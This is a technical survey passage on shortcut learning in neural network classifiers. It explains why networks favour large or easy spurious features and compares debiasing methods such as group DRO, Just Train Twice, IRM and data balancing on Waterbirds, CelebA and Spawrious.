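In the availability experiments, networks relied more on a feature when researchers made it larger, even though its size carried no information about the label. A short calculation shows that this can happen even in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results.

### Two features that always agree

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each input consist of two numbers. One is a shortcut feature equal to a_s·y and the other a core feature equal to a_c·y. The sizes a_s and a_c are fixed, so both features agree with the label in every example. The classifier computes

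score = w_s · (a_s y) + w_c · (a_c y)

and answers with the sign of the score. Both weights start at zero.

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the error. A small increase in w_s improves the score by a_s times the increase, and a small increase in w_c improves it by a_c times the increase. Every training step therefore adds to the two weights in the ratio a_s to a_c. After any number of steps,

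w_s = G · a_s and w_c = G · a_c

where G is the same number for both. To get each feature's contribution to the score, multiply the weight by the feature's size again. The contributions are G·a_s² and G·a_c², so they go as the squares of the sizes.

If the shortcut feature is four times as large as the core feature, it contributes 16 times as much to the model's output. On ordinary examples this is harmless because both contributions favour the right label. On a conflict example, the shortcut feature contributes 16 units towards the wrong label and the core feature contributes 1 unit towards the right one. Longer training increases both contributions but leaves their ratio at 16 to 1. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, since every example pushes the weights in the same ratio.

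The calculation does not depend on which feature the developers intended the model to use. If the core feature were the larger one, the same algorithm would favour it 16 to 1, and the result would not be called a shortcut.

### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, also called log loss. As in Qiu and colleagues' calculation, each example pushes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. If the score favours the right label by m, that probability is

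1 / (1 + e^m)

Under logistic loss, an example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's score. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is 0, and about 0.007 when m is 5. Once a shortcut feature has raised an example's score to 5, the example's gradient on the weights of every other feature is about 75 times smaller than it was at the start.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define this effect precisely in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. This happens in the two-feature example if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, such as 0.05·(w_s² + w_c²). With a core feature of size 1 and no shortcut feature, the core feature contributes 1.63 to the score after training. With a shortcut feature of size 4 added, it contributes only 0.22. The core feature is as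 informative as before, but the shortcut feature has removed most of the error that would have increased the core feature's weight.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs in very wide networks trained on two classes whenever two features have different strengths and training couples them. They also show it in a small experiment, in which they trained a two-layer network to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to fit between the clusters, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimisation algorithm did not restore the curved boundary.

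The theory of gradient starvation predicts that penalising a network's outputs instead of its weights will keep one feature from blocking the learning of another. The researchers tested this on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut feature. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. The new penalty raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered its average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The effect is large and in the predicted direction, but the researchers used a variant of the penalty with four settings, tuned separately for the two hair colours, so some of the gain may come from rebalancing the classes.

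A second test used handwritten digits in red or green. The new penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on test pictures where colour usually indicated the wrong label. This is weaker evidence for starvation because colour was the better predictor in training. It predicted 80% to 90% of the training labels, while the digit's shape could predict at most 75%, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pictures.

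The digit test shows how the penalty works. On pictures that contained only colour, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the shortcut. But the network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

Pezeshki and colleagues argue that starvation can help as well as harm, because ignoring weaker features protects a network from overfitting when the strongest feature also works on the test data.

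### Why a few conflict examples don't solve the problem

In the opening example, the training set contained no conflict examples. Adding some changes the result completely. Let the core feature equal y, and let the shortcut feature be +B or −B, matching the label most of the time but not always. Each example's margin is its score in favour of the right label:

- margin when the features agree: w_c + B·w_s
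- margin when they conflict: w_c − B·w_s

When a linear classifier can label every training example correctly, long training with log loss leads to the max-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares) that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Any positive weight w_s on the shortcut feature lowers the margin on conflict examples. The smallest weights that give every example the required margin are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, so the classifier ignores the shortcut feature however rare the conflict examples are.

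Waterbirds has 240 conflict pictures in its training set, and networks still rely on the background. To explain such failures, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study tasks that are as easy as possible. They impose five conditions:

1. The core feature determines the label perfectly.
2. Its distribution is the same in training and testing.
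3. Within each class, the shortcut feature is independent of the core feature.
4. The shortcut feature takes only two values in training.
5. The two features enter the model as separate inputs.

They find two reasons why a linear classifier can still fail, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

A **geometric skew** arises because a classifier usually needs larger weights to fit more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They do not prove why it happens, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult cases. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to fit the whole training set with it. If it also uses the shortcut feature, it can fit the majority with the shortcut and needs the core feature mainly for the few examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. This requires smaller weights, so the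 max-margin classifier uses both features.

Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the conflict examples, divided by the size needed to fit everything, using the core feature in both cases. When the shortcut feature is +1 or −1, its weight satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w_s is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut feature in a test example then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 falls to −0.2 or less and the classifier mislabels it. If r is 1, the upper bound is zero and the classifier does not use the shortcut feature. The four-point example has r = 1, because one example of each class is as hard to fit as a thousand identical ones.

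A **statistical skew** appears when training stops after a finite time. The first steps increase the shortcut feature's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is how often that feature matches the label. For p = 0.95, the increase is 90% of what a perfect match would produce. Later steps correct this weight, but they get smaller as the error falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut feature's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving it requires training from t to t², for example from 1,000 units of time to 1,000,000.

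The same factor appears in a theorem about very wide networks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). It states that the network learns the shortcut feature faster at the start of training if

β_s · (2p − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features. With p = 0.95, a shortcut feature only about 11% stronger than the core feature is enough. With p = 0.75, it has to be twice as strong.

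Ordinary training sets contain both skews at once. To isolate the statistical one, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every picture in a dataset, adding a shortcut feature that matched the label to one copy and one that contradicted it to the other. They then duplicated the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifier has the largest margin, so any extra reliance on the shortcut feature must come from how training proceeds. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied on the feature more than those trained without the duplicates, for both digits and CIFAR-10.

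They also trained a ResNet on pictures of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a minority green, with the tint unrelated to the animal. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture was green. They attribute this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. A network can therefore misuse a visible property even when that property is balanced across the labels.

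### The role of the loss function

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute shortcut learning to log loss and its tendency to maximise the margin in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example in their artificial data has 300 input numbers. The first is a shortcut feature of size 10 that matches the label 90% of the time, the second is the label itself, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier could label every example correctly using only the second number.

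A model trained on 1,000 examples labelled all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut feature matched the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it did not. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training set and fitted the conflicting examples using chance patterns in the noise, which did not recur in the test data.

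A smaller example shows why this can require smaller weights than using the core feature. Suppose there are ten conflict examples and 1,000 noise numbers:

| | Squared weights needed |
|---|---|
| Core feature only (weight 1) | 1 |
| Shortcut feature of size 10 (weight 0.1) | 0.01 |
| Noise weights that correct the ten conflict examples | about 0.04 |

The shortcut and the memorised noise together carry a penalty of about 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. This figure ignores the small effect that memorising one example has on the others. Including that effect raises the penalty but leaves it far below 1.

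Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut feature than on the core feature when there are few conflict examples, many noise numbers and a large shortcut feature. The proof also covers some models with fewer adjustable weights than training examples, as in the experiment with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Many researchers had attributed shortcuts to models having more weights than examples.

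Puli and colleagues then consider classifiers that give every training example the same margin. With fewer weights than examples, such a classifier must rely on the core feature alone, because the shortcut feature would raise some margins and lower others. Log loss, by contrast, keeps falling as margins grow, even if they grow much faster for some examples than others. They designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, and these reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

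However, log loss cannot be the whole explanation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, nonlinear networks still relied too much on the more available feature when trained with squared error, which also penalises a score for overshooting its target. This does not contradict the theorem about equal margins, which requires a linear classifier and a core feature that determines the label perfectly. In these experiments, the core feature was right only 90% of the time. So changing the loss may not be enough when the core feature is noisy or hard to extract.

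### Model size and memorisation

If a network uses a shortcut and memorises the exceptions, its capacity for memorising should matter. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this by training models of different sizes with reweighting, which makes rare groups count more in the loss. On CelebA, they increased the width of a ResNet-10 (the number of features computed in each layer) from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features that a simple classifier could use.

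| | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit every training picture |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 25.6% | over 60% at the largest widths |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. The small CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group even in training. It could not memorise the rare pictures, so it could reduce its error on them only by learning features that also worked on new pictures.

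Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by a bias towards memorising fewer examples. In one of their simulations, the shortcut feature contradicts the label in 10% of the 3,000 training examples, while the core feature is so noisy that even the best use of it gets about 16% wrong. A large model therefore has to memorise about 300 examples if it relies on the shortcut feature and about 480 if it relies on the core feature. Memorising an example takes extra weight, so the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut.

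The count also suggests when size should stop hurting, and the simulations agree:

- **Balanced groups.** If half the examples are conflict examples, the shortcut requires memorising 1,500 of them. Large models then had a lower worst-group error than every small model.
- **A less informative shortcut feature.** Size did harm only when the shortcut feature was at least as clear a signal of its own value as the core feature was of the label. When the researchers replaced the shortcut feature with noise, larger models did better on the worst group.
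- **Discarding majority examples.** Training on equal numbers from every group, without reweighting, made larger models better on both the average and the worst group. On CelebA this left only 3.4% of the data, but the worst-group error was 15.1%.

The max-margin classifier depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights. A large enough model therefore ends up with the same classifier whether or not the developer reweights the examples, while discarding some of them can change it.

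Without reweighting, the worst-group error in these experiments was high at every model size. Reweighting reduced it in small models but not in large ones, so the finding that size hurts applies only to models trained with reweighting.

By contrast, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, cite experiments by Pham and colleagues in which larger networks improved worst-group performance or left it unchanged. They also study models that predict a number by combining random nonlinear features. They prove that when the majority and the minority follow different rules, increasing such a model's size beyond the point where it fits all the training data improves its predictions for the minority. In a plain linear model, which they tried first, increasing the size could make minority predictions worse.

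The proof shows that a small minority group is not enough to make model size harmful. In the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues, harm also required an informative shortcut feature. The proof's setting has no such feature, since the two groups' inputs look alike and only the relation between input and outcome differs. The proof therefore does not refute the memorisation account.

### Linear and nonlinear networks

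The theorems in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* compare linear networks with networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. Training a very wide two-layer network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts a new example's label from its similarity to the training examples. The kernel is the function that defines this similarity, and it depends on the network's design.

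As in the paper's experiments, feature i has a scaling factor a_i, which represents its availability, and a class average μ_i, which the paper links to its predictivity. The proof asks how much the predictions change when someone rescales one feature slightly. If they change more for the more available feature, the network has an availability bias. For linear networks the difference between the two features is always zero. For ReLU networks the direction of the bias is the sign of

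(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) · (a₁ − a₂)

A positive result means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative result a bias towards the less available one.

If a shortcut feature has a predictivity of 85% and a core feature has 90%, the paper's formula gives class averages of 1.04 and 1.28, whose squares are 1.07 and 1.64. In this example, the core feature's scaling factor is 1.

- If the shortcut feature's factor is 2, the result is (4 × 1.07 − 1.64) × (2 − 1) = 2.64. The network favours the shortcut feature, although it is less predictive.
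- If the factor is 1.2, the result is (1.44 × 1.07 − 1.64) × (1.2 − 1) = −0.02. The core feature's higher predictivity now outweighs the small difference in availability.

The sign changes at a factor of about 1.24. When both features are equally predictive, the more available one always wins.

The result for linear networks seems to contradict the opening calculation, in which a linear classifier favoured the larger feature 16 to 1. The proof assumes almost no noise, so every input lies close to one of two points, and the features agree with the label as they do in the opening example. In the linear kernel's predictions, feature i does contribute in proportion to a_i²μ_i², the same square law as in the opening calculation.

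The paper's measure of bias cannot detect this. Here a linear kernel's predictions all come from a single function, so rescaling a feature as the proof does only multiplies every prediction by the same constant, which the measure then divides out. The theorem therefore does not mean that a linear network weights both features equally.

The paper's experiments also found little bias in linear models, but for a different reason. Those features were noisy, so they often disagreed in the training data, and a linear model trained with squared error then has one best set of weights. If a researcher makes the shortcut feature four times as large, its best weight falls to a quarter and its contribution stays the same. Size therefore affects only how quickly training reaches the solution. When the features always agree, however, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data equally well, and the features'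 sizes determine which pair training finds.

The ReLU theorem is also weaker evidence about predictivity because it involves almost no noise. Both features therefore predict the label almost perfectly whatever their class averages, and μ acts as a second measure of size. The researchers checked their approximations by simulating the exact kernel, but these simulations also had very little noise. The evidence that availability can override predictivity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

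### A proof for a network that learns its own features

Kernel theories treat the network's internal features as nearly fixed during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid this simplification in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

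Each input is a string of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The core feature is the XOR of the first two, which depends on whether they are equal. The third is the shortcut feature and matches the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The rest are noise. Neither of the first two numbers says anything about the label alone, while the third is useful immediately. Training then goes through three phases:

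1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut feature takes the sign that helps the prediction.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The core weights can also grow by a constant factor per step, but they receive a much smaller initial push, by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the shortcut feature.
3. Examples where the features agree now have large margins, so they produce little gradient. The growth of the shortcut weights slows, and the growth of the core weights becomes exponentially small.

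In the third phase, the shortcut suppresses the core feature, which is consistent with gradient starvation. The proof shows that as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the two features agree and 0% on examples where they conflict. This happens with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The proof requires q to shrink towards zero as d grows. In simulations with a larger fixed q, several hidden units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It retained the shortcut feature, with some units specialising in the shortcut and others in XOR.

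For a simplified network with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how fast the core feature grows once the shortcut has reached its equilibrium:

growth rate = 2q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q)

The rate falls from 0.40 when 10% of the examples are conflict examples to 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. The factor 2q(1 − q) is the same remaining error that explained the slow learning in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

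*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* treats parts of a network as competing strategies and finds that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. This seems hard to reconcile with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a network trained on random batches learns the shortcut.

The two results probably describe different situations. The XOR proof assumes batches so large that the random differences between them hardly matter, and it covers only a limited period of training. The game-theoretic result depends on those random differences and describes long-run training. If both are right, small batches might eventually help a network stop relying on a shortcut it learned early, but neither result shows how long that would take for a real image classifier.

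### Assumptions and supporting experiments

The theories differ on whether longer training would help. It would not help in the opening example, where the data contain no conflict examples, or in a model that has already memorised its conflict examples. It would help very slowly with a statistical skew, and faster in the XOR task if fresh conflict examples kept arriving often enough. A developer therefore needs to know which assumptions best match their system.

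| Theory | Main assumptions | Experiments that bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature calculation | Linear classifier; weights start at zero; no noise or conflict examples | A ResNet-18 relied more on a circle's colour as the circle grew |
| Gradient starvation (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Very wide network; log loss; two classes; two coupled features of unequal strength | The crescent experiment; Shah and colleagues' networks, which ignored the photograph once the digit gave the answer |
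| Geometric and statistical skews (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Linear classifier; the five conditions for an easy task; for the geometric skew, weights that grow with the number of examples | Digit and CIFAR-10 tests, including the one with duplicated pictures |
| Margin maximisation (Puli and colleagues) | Linear classifier; perfect core feature; large shortcut feature; few conflict examples; many noise inputs | The 300-number simulation; the Waterbirds network that fitted all 56 waterbirds on land but did badly on new ones |
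| Memorising fewer examples (Sagawa and colleagues) | Linear classifier with many noise inputs; noisy core feature; features agree in at least 99.95% of examples | CelebA and Waterbirds with reweighting, at much weaker correlations than the proof requires; Pham and colleagues' results limit how far it generalises |
| Kernel theorems (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*) | Very wide two-layer network; almost no noise; approximate ReLU kernel | Artificial data in which one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias |
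| XOR proof (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Two-layer ReLU network; small starting weights; large batches of fresh examples; vanishing share of conflict examples | Qiu and colleagues' finding that simpler shortcut features delay the core feature more |

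## Benchmarks and methods for removing shortcuts

When examples that conflict with the shortcut are rare, standard training does little to make a network learn the core feature, so most repair methods give those examples more influence on training. Researchers compare the methods mainly by worst-group accuracy on two benchmarks from Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task. In the CelebA task, gender is the shortcut feature and blond men are the rarest group.

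The best published scores on Waterbirds have risen from about 60% to about 90%. Whether a method would help as much on a new problem depends partly on how much group information it requires.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the average loss that standard training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

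minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Each group's loss is an average, so a group of 56 pictures can matter as much as a group of 3,498.

Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for every group and repeat three steps:

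1. Draw an example from a random group and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

The procedure gives a group with a high loss more weight until the network does better on it. It adds less than 5% to training time, but it requires a group label for every training example.

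Group DRO also fails if the network can memorise the training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero and the method has no high loss to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues let networks memorise the CelebA training set, group DRO and standard training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger than usual, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%. The penalty kept both networks from fitting every training image, and standard training fit the common groups rather than the rare one.

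Models still overfit small groups more than large ones. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Finding conflict examples from a network's mistakes

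Labelling the group of every training picture is expensive, and nobody can do it before someone has noticed the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's early mistakes to find the conflict examples:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect all the training pictures that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on a dataset that repeats those pictures many times and includes all the others once.

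This works only if the first network relies on the shortcut when its training stops, as it did on Waterbirds. There it misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these made up 19% of its mistakes. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and leaves few mistakes to collect. The method could also fail if the network learned both features at once, as in Qiu and colleagues' "staircase" experiments.

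About half of the misclassified pictures showed waterbirds on water, where the background indicates the right label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. When they left these pictures out of the collection, the second network's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the method's benefit therefore seems to come from balancing the two classes, which doesn't require a first network.

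### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) uses training data divided into "environments", such as photographs from different countries. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Mixing the two sets of photographs would discard this information.

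IRM looks for a representation of the picture, Φ, for which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment at once. Solving this exactly would require a separate optimisation for each environment at every step, so the paper replaces it with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies all the network's scores. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, which increases the penalty.

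The cow example shows why this should discourage shortcuts. If a second animal is on grass as often as cows are off it, a network that uses only the grass has an ideal score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first country and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single score is ideal in both, so the network incurs a penalty whichever score it uses. A network that uses the animal's shape can use the same score everywhere.

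Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doesn't need anyone to name the shortcut, but it needs environment labels, and the shortcut's reliability has to differ between environments. If the environments were two countries and 90% of the cows were on grass in both, IRM's penalty could not distinguish grass from the cow's shape.

### Balancing the groups

A much simpler approach is to change the mix of training examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from the small groups more often.

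Subsampling by group reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. These differences are within the margin of error. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. Group DRO was clearly better only on a language task of comparing two sentences.

Both kinds of group balancing need the same group labels as group DRO, but balancing the classes needs only class labels. Reweighting by class scored 86.1% on Waterbirds and 82.9% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because its results stay stable during long training. Reweighting needs careful early stopping, which fits the theory that large networks can memorise the rare examples whatever their weights.

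### The methods side by side

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of pictures, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. It tuned every method with the same number of trials. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the methods described above.

| Method | Extra labels for training | Waterbirds, groups known | CelebA, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown | CelebA, groups unknown |
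|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 69.1% | 62.6% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | Groups | 78.6% | 89.0% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 72.0% | 70.0% | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| IRM | Environments | 74.5% | 63.0% | – | – |
| Resampling | Groups | 77.7% | 87.4% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting | Groups | 86.9% | 89.7% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

In the "groups known" columns, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, so these scores are upper bounds. In the "groups unknown" columns, group DRO and the balancing methods treat each class as a group, and the researchers chose settings by worst-class accuracy on a separate validation set. A method that retrains only the network's last layer had the highest scores in three of the four columns, but it is not shown in the table.

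With group labels, plain reweighting did at least as well as group DRO on both Waterbirds and CelebA. IRM did only slightly better than standard training on CelebA. Without group labels, most of the gains on Waterbirds disappeared, and Just Train Twice did worse than standard training on CelebA.

Raising a classifier's worst-group accuracy can also make it worse in other ways. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the share of the classifier's "blond" answers that were correct fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. The classifier found more of the blond men by calling more people blond. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision on several datasets. In medical diagnosis, it could cause many more false alarms.

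### How much of the improvement is real

The gain from a method depends heavily on how well researchers tune the standard network that they compare it with. Three papers report worst-group accuracy for both standard training and Just Train Twice, using ResNet-50 and choosing settings with the help of group labels:

| | Waterbirds: standard → Just Train Twice | CelebA: standard → Just Train Twice |
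|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% → 85.6% | 79.7% → 75.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% → 72.0% | 62.6% → 70.0% |

The gain on Waterbirds is 14 points in the first paper but only 0.1 points in the second, by Idrissi and colleagues, where standard training did much better. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times, so their baseline is unlikely to be an accident.

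An unfamiliar method can also perform worse because it is poorly tuned. Group DRO scored 91.4% on Waterbirds in the original paper by Sagawa and colleagues but 78.6% in Yang and colleagues' comparison. When tuning ResNets, Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size but not the penalty on large weights, which Sagawa and colleagues had found to be crucial. This may explain much of the difference.

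Methods that train without group labels usually still need them for tuning. For Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats by measuring worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A labelled set of 119 pictures was enough on Waterbirds, but someone has to know what to label. Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence in all seven methods they tested. Without group labels for validation, average scores over four benchmarks fell by 10 to 24 points.

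Yang and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. Models chosen this way scored only 2.4 points lower on average than models chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test set, while models chosen by overall accuracy scored 10.2 points lower. The rule may work well because the hardest group in both Waterbirds and CelebA belongs to the rarer class. In a dataset with equally common classes, it might not rule out models that rely on the shortcut.

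Group labels also cover only the shortcuts someone has thought of. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on images with several shortcuts and found that methods that reduced reliance on one could increase reliance on another. Gradient starvation would predict this, since removing the strongest shortcut feature lets the network learn the next strongest one. A benchmark that measures only the first shortcut would show an improvement and miss the increased reliance on the second.

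### Harder benchmarks

Waterbirds and CelebA always include some conflict examples in training, and every method above except IRM works by finding them or giving them more weight. A harder test leaves them out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed from seven existing datasets in which the test pictures come from a source absent from training. For example, a network might train on photographs and be tested on cartoons. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) recounts that, after careful tuning, standard training did about as well on average as the methods designed for this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested that some of these tasks may be impossible to learn from the training data.

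DomainBed mostly measures how well networks classify new kinds of pictures, which is a different problem from reversing a shortcut. Lynch and colleagues therefore designed Spawrious to include both unseen combinations and a strong shortcut. It contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and used automatic captions to discard those that didn't show a dog.

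The dataset comes in two types, each with three levels of difficulty:

- **One-to-one.** Each breed has its own usual background. In the hard version, bulldogs appear mostly in the jungle and dachshunds mostly in the mountains, with a few of every breed on a beach. At test time, all the bulldogs are in the mountains.
- **Many-to-many.** Two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two others. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

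In both examples, the training set has no bulldogs in the mountains, so there is no rare group to give more weight. Class balancing doesn't help either, because all breeds are equally common. A network that used only the background would score 0% on the test. In the many-to-many type, it also could not fully learn the training labels, because the background only narrows the answer to two breeds.

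Lynch and colleagues gave every method two training environments. In the one-to-one type, the usual background appears in 97% of the pictures in one environment and 87% in the other, which is the kind of variation that IRM needs. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Average over all six versions | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.2% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 60.9% |
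| IRM | 71.9% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 77.5% | 68.0% |

CORAL penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the same backgrounds as in training, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished between them.

The differences between methods are larger than in DomainBed, but the ranking is not stable. With the smaller ResNet-18, MMD-AAE did best and IRM did worse than standard training. With ResNet-50, MMD-AAE did only about as well as standard training. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by how badly standard training did on them, which may make the other methods look slightly better.

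Yang and colleagues found a similar limit on other datasets. Balancing the data did not improve on standard training when the test set included attributes absent from the training data.

### Modelling the whole picture

All the methods so far train a network to predict the label from the picture. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead train a network to model the picture given the label. To classify a new picture x, they use Bayes' rule:

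p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y)

The classifier chooses the label that makes the picture most likely, after allowing for how common the label is. For images, Li and colleagues use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They add random noise to the test picture, and the model predicts that noise once for each possible label. They repeat this with 100 samples of noise and choose the label with the lowest average prediction error.

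To see why this should weaken a shortcut, split a bird picture into its background and the bird itself:

log p(picture | y) = log p + log p(bird | background, y)

Once an ordinary classifier can label a picture of a bird from its background, it gets little further training signal from that picture. A generative model that has learned the backgrounds perfectly has reduced only the part of its loss that comes from them. By learning what the birds look like, it can still reduce its loss on every picture, including those where the bird appears against its usual background.

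The model also has to weigh the two features by how strongly each one favours a label. Suppose a water background is 19 times as likely with a waterbird as with a landbird. In an image of a landbird over water, the background then adds ln 19 = 2.9 in favour of the wrong label. If the details of the bird are 1,000 times as likely for a landbird, they add ln 1,000 = 6.9 in favour of the right label, so the model classifies the image correctly. In an ideal model, a larger lake would not change this much. Once part of the lake is visible, the rest is about equally likely under either label, so it adds little evidence. Large features would then lose the advantage they have in ordinary networks.

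Li and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation on a text benchmark by measuring how strongly each example changed the model during training. The effect of majority examples soon fell to almost nothing for the ordinary classifier, but stayed about the same for the generative classifier and even rose slightly.

They then compared worst-group accuracy without using group labels for training or tuning:

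| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| Class balancing | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% |

The baselines are far lower than in Yang and colleagues' table because Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch, while most other papers start from a network trained on ImageNet. The generative classifier has a very large gain on Waterbirds but is only half a point better than class balancing on CelebA.

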